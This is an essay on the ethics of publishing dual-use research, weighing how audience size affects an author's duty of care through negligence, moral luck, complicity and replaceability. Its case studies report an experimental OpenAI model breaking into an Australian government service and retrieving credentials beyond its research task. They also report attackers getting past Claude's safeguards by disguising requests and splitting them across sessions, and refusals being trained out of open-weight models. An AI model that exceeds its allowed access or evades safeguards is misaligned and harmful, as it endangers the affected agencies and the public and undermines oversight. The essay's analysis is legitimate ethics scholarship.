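Some scientists have claimed an exemption. Percy Bridgman, a physicist and Nobel laureate, wrote in 1947 that scientists could accept no artificial limits on their tools or subjects. Heather Douglas compares this with the real exemption for defence lawyers, who need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Nobody has a similar job in science, and often only the researchers themselves could do it. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, for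 example, Hans Bethe, a physicist on the project, worked out that the explosion could not set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Knowledge is also not valuable enough to excuse everything, since parents would not hand over their children for chemical tests, however much scientists might learn.

She also writes that a scientist's duty of care is of the same kind as a driver's, but the burden is much greater because scientists can do more harm and good and work on less familiar ground. Their power makes it more urgent to fulfil the duty, but is not the basis of it. She is comparing scientists with other people, but the same reasoning applies when comparing famous scientists with obscure ones. The student with 200 readers and the researcher with two million would have the same duty not to be negligent or reckless, but the researcher would have to do more to fulfil it.

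### How a larger audience makes misuse foreseeable

People usually judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have foreseen in the same circumstances. Heather Douglas thinks this test is easier to apply to scientists than to most people, because scientists belong to close-knit communities that routinely discuss the implications of their work. If a researcher can explain in a grant application who will benefit from a method, they can usually work out who might abuse it. In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, declared that scientists should always consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, and that a good conscience does not justify ignoring possible misuse. Academies from more than 60 countries endorsed the statement, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

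A reasonable person might ignore a remote chance of misuse, but a large audience can make misuse much more likely. If each reader has a one in a million chance of misusing the software method, as in the audience model, the chance that at least one does is 0.02% for the student's readers and 86% for the researcher's. The student therefore has a fair excuse for not thinking of misuse, but a researcher who makes the same oversight does not.

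Reach affects whether an author is negligent only when the chance that any one reader will misuse the work falls in a middle range. If that chance is one in a thousand, a student with 200 readers already faces an 18% chance of misuse, and both the student and a researcher with two million readers are negligent if they ignore it. If it is one in a billion, the researcher faces only a 0.2% chance of misuse, and perhaps neither is negligent. Nobody knows this probability for a new AI method, but the researcher needs to be far more confident than the student that it is tiny.

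A large audience also gives its author more evidence about who is in it. Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, compares a scientist who publishes a dangerous method to someone who points out a pile of stones and mentions that people could throw them through windows. In some settings that would be morally neutral. It may be negligent if people nearby are looking for stones to throw and the scientist should have known. An author with two million readers can be fairly sure that a few of them are looking for stones. (So can a student whose 200 readers belong to a criminal forum.)

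Readers' messages can turn negligence into recklessness, because after the first warning an author can't claim not to have realised the danger. If one reader in 10,000 writes to point out a danger, the researcher will get about 200 such messages and the student will probably get none. Some authors recognise the danger without being told. In the survey of papers on hacking agents, researchers often acknowledged dual-use potential without reporting a countermeasure. If the risk was unreasonable and they in fact did nothing about it, their fault was closer to recklessness than negligence.

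A large audience makes it more likely that somebody will find a misuse no expert has thought of, without helping the author predict it. The author can't take specific precautions against a use that nobody can describe, but can release the work in a form that lets them respond later.

### Which harms a scientist has to prevent

Scientists can foresee many harms that it isn't their job to prevent. The ethicist Frida Kuhlau has tried to draw the line for biology. As The Ethics Blog summarises her dissertation, researchers should always consider the possible negative implications of their work, report activities of concern, and be prepared to limit the spread of some results. In 2008, she and her colleagues proposed that life scientists have to prevent a harm if it meets five criteria:

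1. The harm falls within their professional responsibility.
2. They have the professional capacity and ability to prevent it.
3. They can reasonably foresee it.
4. It is proportionally greater than the benefits.
5. Nobody can prevent it more easily by other means.

Criminals could use the software method to carry out break-ins. Both authors are professionally responsible for what they post, and both can remove the parts of the program that only an intruder needs, but neither could prevent every break-in. Kuhlau and her colleagues similarly conclude that life scientists are not responsible for preventing bioterrorism as such. Nobody else could prevent the misuse more easily, because a method has no single owner who could fix it. The maintainers could more easily prevent misuse of flaws that the authors have already found, but only if somebody tells them about those flaws.

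The balance of harm and benefit depends on whether you assess the whole post or its parts. On the figures used earlier, the whole post does more good than harm, so neither author has to withhold it. But the parts that only an intruder needs add harm without helping defenders, so they clearly meet the criterion.

That leaves foreseeability, where the audience matters. An 86% chance of misuse is foreseeable on any definition, while a 0.02% chance arguably isn't, so the researcher has to remove the intruder's parts and the student probably doesn't.

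The criteria don't settle how much effort is too much, though. Even the student should probably remove the parts if it takes ten minutes, but it is unclear whether even the researcher must if it takes a year.

### Weighing the cost of care

American courts have a well-known formula for this. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a court had to decide whether the owner of a barge should have kept an attendant on board. The barge had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody on it, hit a tanker and sunk. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. The owner was negligent for not taking the precaution if

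B < P × L

*Dual-use decision making* quotes Miller and Selgelid, who measure the danger of a dual-use research programme by its expected harm, which is the probability of harm (P) multiplied by its size (L). The Hand formula also compares the expected harm with the burden of taking precautions against it.

Few precautions remove the whole risk, so a researcher should compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. In the software case, removing the intruder's parts costs $5,000 and prevents $2.50 of expected harm per reader. By the Hand formula, anyone with more than 2,000 readers has to remove them.

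But an author doesn't know how many readers a post will get. Suppose the student's posts almost always reach 200 people, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that a famous account will share this one with two million. The expected audience is then about 2,200 (0.999 × 200 + 0.001 × 2,000,000), and removing the intruder's parts prevents about $5,500 of expected harm. The student should do the work, even though the post will almost certainly reach only 200 people. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected audience is about 220, the work prevents about $550 of expected harm, and the student can reasonably skip it.

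Authors with small followings should consider how far a post could spread, as well as how far their posts usually spread. A famous account is more likely to share a working program with a striking demonstration than a page of equations.

The Hand formula has several limits as a guide to what authors owe. One is that it makes the duty grow with the audience only if the precaution costs about the same for any number of readers. Suppose the authors could halve the misuse by vetting each reader instead. At $3 a reader, vetting costs more than the harm it prevents, so neither author has to do it, but at $2 a reader both do.

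It is also unclear whose burden B should include. If an author withholds code, most of the burden may fall on defenders, who have to rebuild the code. An author who counts only their own time would then underestimate B.

Some philosophers object to the trade-off. Heather Douglas notes that utilitarian accounts of negligence have been standard, but that Kenneth Simons argues for a deontological one, which would judge a risk partly by what we owe to each person exposed to it. A hospital that loses its records to a ransom attack does not benefit from what other companies saved by using the method well.

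Finally, P is often little more than a guess. One response is a precautionary principle, such as the one Kuhlau and her colleagues later proposed for the life sciences, under which a "serious and credible concern" about harm is enough to oblige the scientific community to take precautions. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports that Steve Clarke asks why cost-benefit analysis should need this supplement, since an analyst can already count a plausible and serious risk. He seems right about careful analysts, but the principle is more useful when a careless analyst has no data on misuse and therefore sets P to zero.

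### Restraint, and relief from it

Sometimes the only adequate precaution is not to publish, or not to do the research. In *On Genies and Bottles*, Koepsell (2009) argues that individual scientists have a duty of restraint in such cases. His extreme example is ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches and ends almost all life on Earth.

Koepsell proposes what he calls a crude utilitarian calculus. A scientist estimates the risk of the research (R), the likelihood that somebody else will independently discover and use the result (L), and the potential benefit of investigating it now (P). The scientist may go ahead only if

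L + P > R

Koepsell gives ice-nine R = 100, L = 99 and P = 0, so nobody should investigate it beyond theory. For present-day smallpox research he suggests R = 90, L = 70 and P = 10, and those values don't justify the research either.

The arithmetic adds a likelihood to a benefit, which are different kinds of quantity, so the scores shouldn't be relied on heavily. It also lets authors with large audiences make further research easier to justify, because publishing a dangerous result widely makes others more likely to use it, which raises L. Koepsell avoids this problem by adding a separate duty not to raise L by spreading dangerous knowledge, unless its potential benefits make that imperative. The well-known researcher could breach this duty much more seriously than the student by telling more people.

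Ehni agrees that scientists must sometimes hold back, but is less strict about when. He treats four duties as imperfect duties in Immanuel Kant's sense: to stop some research, to look systematically for dual-use dangers, to inform public authorities about them, and to keep some results secret. Ehni argues that a rule of never stopping research would not contradict itself, but that rational people would not want everyone to follow it, because the research might harm them. Scientists therefore have a duty to stop in some cases, but they need judgement to tell which.

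Ehni also disagrees with Koepsell about who should be responsible. Koepsell wants scientists to do the calculation themselves before they share an idea, and suggests that funders could require training in ethics. Ehni thinks long-term risks are so hard to predict that the responsibility can be "far too great for a single editor and a single scientist". He wants scientific bodies and governments to take over as much of it as possible. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* also recommends dividing the responsibility, because scientists tend to make mistakes when they weigh the risks and benefits themselves.

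Ehni's view leaves the well-known researcher less freedom than it seems to. An imperfect duty to warn the authorities lets a scientist use discretion over minor risks, but it would be odd to use that discretion to stay silent just before giving an attack tool to two million people. Ehni can also relieve scientists of the decision only where some institution is ready to make it, and a researcher who posts to a personal account has no editor or committee to consult. Until somebody sets up such a body, Koepsell is right that the researcher has to weigh the decision.

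### A post that spreads too far

Suppose the student took every precaution that a reasonable forecast warranted. Then a famous account shared the post, two million people saw it, and one of them used the method to extort money from a hospital. Does the student deserve blame for reaching two million people, or only for what the student could have expected?

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams raised the general problem, moral luck, in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel observed that people blame a negligent driver who kills a child far more than an equally negligent driver who hits no one. Only luck separates the two drivers, so the difference in blame conflicts with the idea that people are answerable only for what they control. Luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face, so Nagel thought that applying this idea consistently would leave almost nothing to blame people for.

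Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that even a very sympathetic bystander won't, and people would think less of him if he didn't. Williams called this agent-regret and said it often comes with a wish to make amends. Similarly, Ehni writes that if a scientist's published method leads to an attack, whether the scientist feels guilty may depend on character, but the guilt would hardly be totally unjustified.

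Susan Wolf, in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), argues that two equally negligent drivers deserve equal blame, even if only one of them kills a child. She adds that if that driver merely remarked that he was no worse than the other, he would lack the virtue of being ready to take responsibility for the effects of his actions. David Enoch, in a 2012 paper on what he calls penumbral agency, argues that even a blameless person can have a duty to take responsibility for something they were not responsible for before. On both views, bad luck can increase what people have to do afterwards without increasing the blame they deserve.

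The student's blame should depend on the audience that the student ought to have allowed for. If the famous account had a one in a thousand chance of sharing the post, skipping the $5,000 precaution was negligent, and would have been just as negligent if only the usual 200 people had read the post. If the chance was one in 100,000, skipping the precaution was not negligent, even with two million readers. Judging authors by the audience they actually expect would excuse those who never think about it, while judging them by the audience they end up with would make the student's blame depend on whether the famous account happened to share the post.

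Tiffany holds that the harm an act causes can make the act worse. If so, a careless student whose post happens to spread deserves more blame than an equally careless one whose post doesn't. Koepsell argues that a lawyer who lies deserves moral judgement even if the lie injures nobody, but this shows only that blame doesn't require harm, and harm could still add to it. Still, much of the feeling that the student with two million readers is morally worse off may come from how much more that student now has to put right. Critics should also be careful with hindsight, because once a post has spread, its spread tends to look inevitable.

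### Duties after release

By the afternoon the student can see that two million people have the method, so whatever they do next is a new choice with different stakes. Williams-Jones notes that responsibility also arises after the fact, when unintended harms emerge. A student who was blameless that morning could be reckless later the same day if they see the first reports of break-ins and do nothing.

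Authors can then limit the damage in four main ways: monitoring, correcting, warning and withdrawing. The last three depend on monitoring, because an author can't respond to misuse without knowing about it. An author with 200 readers may only need to glance at the replies, but one with two million may need to follow reports of attacks for weeks or ask a colleague to help.

The author can correct the post by replacing the program with a version without the parts an intruder would use, or by publishing a way to detect use of the original. The well-known researcher has an advantage because many of the same followers will see the correction. The student may have no way to reach the strangers who saw the post through someone else's account, except by asking that person to share the correction too.

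Warnings should go to people who can act on them, such as the maintainers of the programs under attack. Withdrawing a post keeps it from some new readers but doesn't remove existing copies, and deleting it conspicuously may draw harmful attention to its contents.

How much a researcher can do when their work reaches further than they forecast depends on how they released it. *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* observes that once scientists have published a dangerous experiment, controlling access to the information is nearly impossible. A developer who has released model weights for download can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once.

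This difference matters both before and after release. If people's duties depend partly on what they can prevent, as Kuhlau and her colleagues hold, the provider of a hosted model owes more after release than someone who publishes a paper, because the provider can do more. Researchers who release a paper or downloadable weights give up most chances to repair a mistake, so they have reason to take more care beforehand, particularly if the work might spread much further than usual.

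#### Anthropic and the misuse of Claude

Anthropic mostly sells its Claude models as a hosted service, so it can monitor them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which it published in September 2026, describes misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic writes that it is publishing the cases because it believes it has a responsibility to disclose them.

In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed.

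Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information about the threat with public and private partners. It also used findings from its weapons investigations to improve its safeguards, and recently added filters that detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons. But the group had already built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude, so withdrawing access to the model could not undo that work.

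Another case shows how much harder it is to control a model that users run themselves. A researcher in China used Claude to build software for choosing which air defences to jam or attack, and later set the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also connected the software to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the researcher from Claude, but no provider could switch off the second model.

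Monitoring also forces a provider to make hard decisions about dual use for individual requests. In May, Anthropic's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on the chikungunya virus. According to Salon, the research might have led to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus, and the proposed site was a military research institute. After publishing a paper, a researcher has neither the opportunity nor the need to make such decisions about each reader.

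All this evidence comes from Anthropic itself. The company chose its most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common misuse is or how much of it went unnoticed.

A detailed warning can itself be dual-use. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks with little human help, and by September 2026 it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated. Attackers may well have learned the method elsewhere, because anyone can download tools that do much the same. Still, Anthropic has many readers, and it should take as much care with a report on misuse as with anything else that could help an attacker.

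#### OpenAI and the Australian government

OpenAI's Australian case involved an experimental internal model that was not meant to have public users. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing it without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

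Instead, the model broke into the statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to OpenAI's account, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model ran commands on the service, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. The review also found activity affecting systems at three other Australian agencies, though the model appears to have obtained only public material from at least one of them.

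Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of earlier training and testing. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the service, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

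Whether OpenAI was negligent in June is debatable. It ran the model with fewer safeguards than usual, but its agents didn't attack the AI company Hugging Face, which prompted the review, until July. The delay in August and September is much easier to judge. OpenAI knew about the break-in by 12 August but waited another 29 days to warn Services Australia. During that time, the agency couldn't repair a weakness it didn't know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

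For comparison, the European Union's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe, according to Fortune (2026). But those reports go to a regulator, and a victim may need to hear sooner.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He said OpenAI had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

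The warning was also inaccurate, despite the extra weeks. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its later statement said that the model had retrieved some. While Services Australia relied on the email, it had less reason to change the credentials.

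## When someone else does the harm or would have published anyway

In the Australian case, OpenAI's own model broke into the government's system. But when an author posts a method for finding software flaws and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital, the criminal chose to do the harm, and the author may have hoped that hospitals would use the method to protect themselves. Many people think that a stranger's free choice greatly reduces the author's responsibility. Authors also often argue that someone else would soon have published the same thing. If either argument works, it might excuse the well-known researcher as fully as the student, whatever the size of their audiences.

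### Reasons to discount misuse

Thomas Douglas lists three reasons a scientist might give for counting misuse less heavily than the expected-value procedure does. His example is synthetic biology research aimed at curing cancer that could also help someone wage biological war.

- The scientist only allows the misuse to happen, but causes some of the good results, such as the new knowledge itself.
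- The scientist foresees the misuse without intending it, but does intend the cure.
- The misuse depends on someone else's immoral act, so the scientist is at most an accomplice.

Douglas takes no position on whether these reasons are sound. The distinction between causing and allowing harm seems the weakest of them for published work. People usually allow a harm by failing to stop something already under way, like a passer-by who leaves a man to drown. An author who posts an attack program has instead supplied something the criminal uses. If the author merely allows the break-ins because readers carry them out, the author also merely allows the repairs, which readers also carry out. Giving less weight to what an author merely allows would then reduce the harms and benefits equally, and the balance between them would not change.

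Intention is different, because both authors intend the repairs and not the break-ins. If this, or the criminal's free choice, justifies discounting the harm, the discount can be included in the calculation, as Douglas suggests, by weighting outcomes for intention as well as probability. In the audience model for the flu result, with one possible attack and a fixed benefit, expected harm equals expected benefit at about 25,300 readers. If misuse gets half its normal weight, they are equal at about 51,300 readers, and if it gets a tenth, at about 288,000. An author with two million readers has far more than any of these. To ignore the audience altogether in this example, you would have to give a death from misuse less than a fortieth of the weight of a life the vaccine saves.

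### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to say when a person may cause a harm that they foresee but don't intend. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who thought that private citizens must never kill intentionally but may fight off an attacker, even if the attacker dies. Suzanne Uniacke, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), examines whether the doctrine applies to dual-use research. In its traditional form, it permits an act with a bad effect under four conditions:

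1. The act itself is good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect comes directly from the act, and not from the bad effect.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.

In Uniacke's example, a driver's brakes fail on a hill. She swerves to avoid oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing, although she may hit a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. Hitting the pedestrian does nothing to save the children, and she would be glad if it didn't happen. Using an innocent person as a human shield would be different, because the plan works only through the harm. Swerving towards the pedestrian to spare a dog would fail the fourth condition, proportionality.

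The student and the researcher both meet the first three conditions. Posting instructions is not wrong in itself, they want defenders to benefit, and the repairs don't come about through the break-ins. (An author who hoped that a wave of break-ins would frighten companies into spending more on security would fail the second and third.) Whether they may post therefore depends on proportionality, where the size of the audience matters again. In fuller statements of the doctrine, a morally certain harm weighs more than a probable one. In the audience model, misuse is a remote possibility for the student but very likely for the researcher, so the researcher needs a much larger good to justify posting.

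The researcher may have one, since a larger audience can also make more repairs. With the earlier figures of $10 of expected benefit and $5 of expected harm per reader, the benefit is twice the harm at any audience size, so both authors pass. The researcher fails where harm keeps growing with the audience after the benefit has levelled off. Under the doctrine, people must also avoid the bad effect if they can get the good one without it. Uniacke's driver should at least sound her horn, and an author should at least remove the parts of the program that only an intruder needs.

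Uniacke does not regard dual-use research as a typical case of double effect, because the harm is usually uncertain and depends on a stranger's decision. Her closest parallel is a bartender who takes the job knowing that, however careful they are, they will almost certainly one day serve someone who then drives drunk. Presumably no single customer looks especially dangerous, but serving so many makes the harm almost certain. An author with two million readers can face the same near-certainty of harm within a morning.

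Uniacke contrasts the bartender with a person who refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding, knowing that they may torture a hostage in revenge. The refusal doesn't give the Gestapo the means to torture anyone, whereas the bartender supplies the drink. She concludes that people are answerable for a harm that someone else does if they could reasonably foresee it and they provided the means or the opportunity. Neither condition requires knowing who will do the harm. She thinks the duty not to provide others with the means of doing harm is strong but not absolute, and that anyone who has provided those means has a stricter duty than a bystander to prevent the harm.

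### Complicity with strangers

An accomplice contributes to a wrong that somebody else commits. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, however little difference their own part makes. He discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made much difference to the destruction. On his view, someone who posts the software method on a criminal forum to help with break-ins is accountable for them, even if the forum's members already had the method. The student and the researcher are trying to help defenders, so on his view they aren't taking part in any break-in, whether they have 200 readers or two million.

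Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a lower bar for complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They count people as accomplices if they contribute to a wrong and know, or should know, that they are doing so, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose. How much blame accomplices deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly they acted, how much their contribution mattered, and whether they shared the purpose. Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity is sometimes justified. One of their cases is the aid agencies that fed Rwandan refugees in 1994, in camps that the perpetrators of the genocide controlled. The food kept innocent people alive but also strengthened the killers. Publishing dual-use research is much more like providing that aid than like taking part in the bombing of Dresden.

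Suppose the student emails the program to a man who has asked how to get into a particular hospital's network, and there is a 50% chance that he will break in. The researcher posts the program to two million people, each with a one in a million chance of using it to break in somewhere. Most people would call the student the accomplice, even though the researcher should expect two break-ins and the student only half of one.

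They would have good reasons. The student knows who the man is and what he wants, and could turn him away without denying the program to anyone who would use it well. The researcher can't turn away the two dangerous readers without turning away everyone else. On Lepora and Goodin's factors, then, a large anonymous audience makes the researcher less complicit in any particular break-in. But the researcher is no less answerable for the total if it's predictable that about two readers will break in somewhere, even without knowing which two. The researcher is much like a manufacturer who knows that a few of every million units will injure somebody. Few would call the manufacturer an accomplice in each injury, but most would expect a safer product. But if one of the two million readers writes in with a plan to rob a hospital and the researcher answers his questions, the researcher becomes an accomplice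 in the ordinary sense.

Under American law on aiding terrorism, it counts in a supplier's favour that its product or service is generally available. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a statute that covers anyone who aids and abets such an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that the companies knew Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it.

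The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the companies had offered their services to the general public and had treated Islamic State like any other user. Criminals also use mobile phones and email, but people don't normally think that the phone company aids and abets their crimes. The weaker the link between the help and a particular attack, the stronger the evidence must be that the defendant meant to help. The Court left open the possibility of liability when someone provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells a terrorist group something especially dangerous. It cited a 1943 case about a company that mailed a doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could use.

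That ruling concerns the meaning of one statute and leaves open what the companies morally ought to have done. A person can be careless without aiding and abetting anyone. An attack program is also more specialised than a telephone service, so the comparison with phones may not apply to it.

### "Someone else would have done it"

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

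Hinton was appealing to replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have produced the same result anyway. Douglas accommodates this easily. If another team might make the same discovery, a scientist should compare the expected outcomes of going ahead and of dropping the project. His flu project had an expected loss of 2,500 lives, assuming nobody else would do it. If there is instead an 80% chance that another team will do it, with the same consequences, dropping the project has an expected loss of 2,000 lives, so going ahead adds 500 to the expected loss.

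The chance that the other team will make the discovery reduces the stakes by four fifths, but dropping the project is still the better choice. If the other team were certain to make it, the choice would make no difference. Replaceability reduces the benefits in the same proportion as the harms, so researchers who say the dangerous part of their work would have come out anyway should usually say the same of the useful part.

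The better choice changes only if the other team would act differently. If it would publish so carelessly that the expected loss was 4,000 lives, dropping the project would lead to an expected loss of 3,200, which is 700 more than going ahead. The replaceability argument is most persuasive in this kind of case, but also easiest to abuse, because nearly every team believes it is more careful than its rivals.

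#### Acts that seem to make no difference

Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one example, a hundred armed bandits raid a hundred villagers at lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers still lose their lunch, although none of them would notice the loss of one bean. Glover concludes that a share of a harm counts even when it is too small to notice. His conclusion answers a researcher who says that one more post will make no noticeable difference to the world's cybercrime.

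A researcher may argue that the identical post would have appeared anyway. Glover allows that this argument can succeed, but people who use it often forget the side effects of refusing, such as the example a refusal sets. These effects depend on who refuses. If a student declines to post, hardly anyone will know, but if the researcher declines and explains why, some of the people who would have posted instead may think again. The researcher may therefore be harder to replace than they seem.

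In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argues that both act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm someone. By the same reasoning, if five researchers post the same attack program on the same day, none of them is excused by the fact that the other four posted it too. But Parfit's argument covers people who act, and it is less clear what it implies about a rival who would have posted a month later but never did because another researcher posted first.

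Bernard Williams raised a different objection in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and push the research further. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning cuts George off from the convictions he lives by, as if it didn't matter that *he* would be the one making the weapons. A researcher could likewise accept that a result is inevitable and still refuse to produce it. This reason doesn't depend on the reach of the work, so it applies equally to the student and the researcher.

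### Who gets the head start

People who say a result would have come out anyway rarely say when. Suppose the software method will certainly become public in a year. Once attackers have it, they do $1 million of damage a month until defenders finish repairs that stop the damage completely. The repairs take six months from the day defenders get the method.

| Who gets the method early | Attackers start in | Repairs finish in | Damage |
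|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | month 12 | month 18 | $6 million |
| Everybody, now | month 0 | month 6 | $6 million |
| Only attackers, now | month 0 | month 18 | $18 million |
| Only defenders, now | month 12 | month 6 | none |

The method is equally inevitable in every row. Publishing it to everybody now brings the damage forward by a year without adding to it, though the victims may be different people. Giving attackers a year's head start adds $12 million of damage, while giving defenders one prevents $6 million. An author who argues that the method was inevitable therefore still has to say who would have had it first.

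A large public audience can't give defenders a head start, because it includes attackers. The researcher could give defenders one only by telling the maintainers privately and posting later. The student might accidentally give attackers a head start if the 200 readers include members of a criminal forum but nobody who maintains software.

In this example, a six-month head start would protect defenders as well as a year would. Closed AI models, whose developers keep the weights private, lead the best open ones by roughly six months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. The essay treats this lead as time to issue warnings and prepare, chiefly against AI systems that might try to take control, and presents human misuse as the greater worry. The lead may be shrinking, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as rapidly closing the gap. If it fell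 to three months and repairs still took six, attackers in the example would do $3 million of damage in the three months before repairs were finished.

Some developers create a head start on purpose. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it published the weights. Z.AI employees co-wrote the paper, so this is the company's own account.

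### Replaceable results and irreplaceable audiences

Even when someone else would have published the same result, a well-known researcher can greatly increase the number of people who get it. Suppose a rival with 5,000 readers is about to post the same program on the same day. If the researcher keeps quiet, 5,000 people get it. If the researcher posts as well, about two million more do. On the earlier figures, and assuming that few people follow both, the researcher's post adds nearly $10 million of expected harm and $20 million of expected benefit, although it adds nothing to science.

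If the rival has the two million readers and the student's 200 readers all follow the rival, the student's post adds almost nothing. "Someone else would have published it" is therefore a much better excuse for the student than for the researcher, because people with small audiences are easier to replace.

The same point applies to companies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider a terrorist who wants an AI model's help with a biological weapon. An obscure model with weak safeguards may already be able to help, but the terrorist may not know that and may turn to a famous model instead. If the famous model's developer relaxes its safeguards because the obscure model's are weak, the terrorist may get help they would not otherwise have obtained.

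Weissburg and colleagues found that shared papers were cited more than their matches, which suggests that equivalent work doesn't automatically get the same attention. Likewise, other people had been giving warnings like Hinton's about AI for years, but newspapers around the world carried his in 2023 because of who he was.

But a prominent researcher's reach can be replaceable too. If a program is striking enough, someone with a large following will probably find the student's post and share it, so the researcher's silence would delay its spread by only a few days. A prominent author who appeals to replaceability should therefore ask both whether the work would have existed anyway and whether it would have reached the same people at about the same time.

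### Marginal risk

In the debate on open AI models, people make this comparison under the name of marginal risk. The idea is older in nuclear energy and transport. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) brought it into the AI debate with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask how much an open model adds to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already make possible. Their assessment has six steps:

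1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They then assessed two risks themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully for this purpose. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make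 such images with Photoshop, but an open model adapted to a particular victim lets an unskilled person produce them easily. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so nobody can withdraw them.

Both judgements are from February 2024, and the one about software flaws is now out of date. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have since become far better at finding flaws. In Project Glasswing, defenders got the better tool first, but only because Anthropic kept the model closed and chose who could use it.

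#### Evidence on recent models

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it tested the model and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls that standard a moving target and notes that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Their releases arguably support OpenAI's decision, since the capability would have become available anyway, but the next developer can now compare its model with all three and reach the same conclusion.

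Tse and colleagues agree that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well behind. This makes sense if replaceability matters, because the leading model is the hardest to replace. But they report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, so the claim that most recent models add little risk rests at least as much on assumption as on evidence.

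Even a careful comparison can use the wrong version of the model. An open-weight model may refuse dangerous requests on the day of release, but a skilled team can train the refusals away and publish the altered version for others to use. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test what such a team could make the model do. Their point also weakens the argument that a developer is less responsible because misuse takes skill, since only one of the people who download the model needs that skill.

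### When small margins add up

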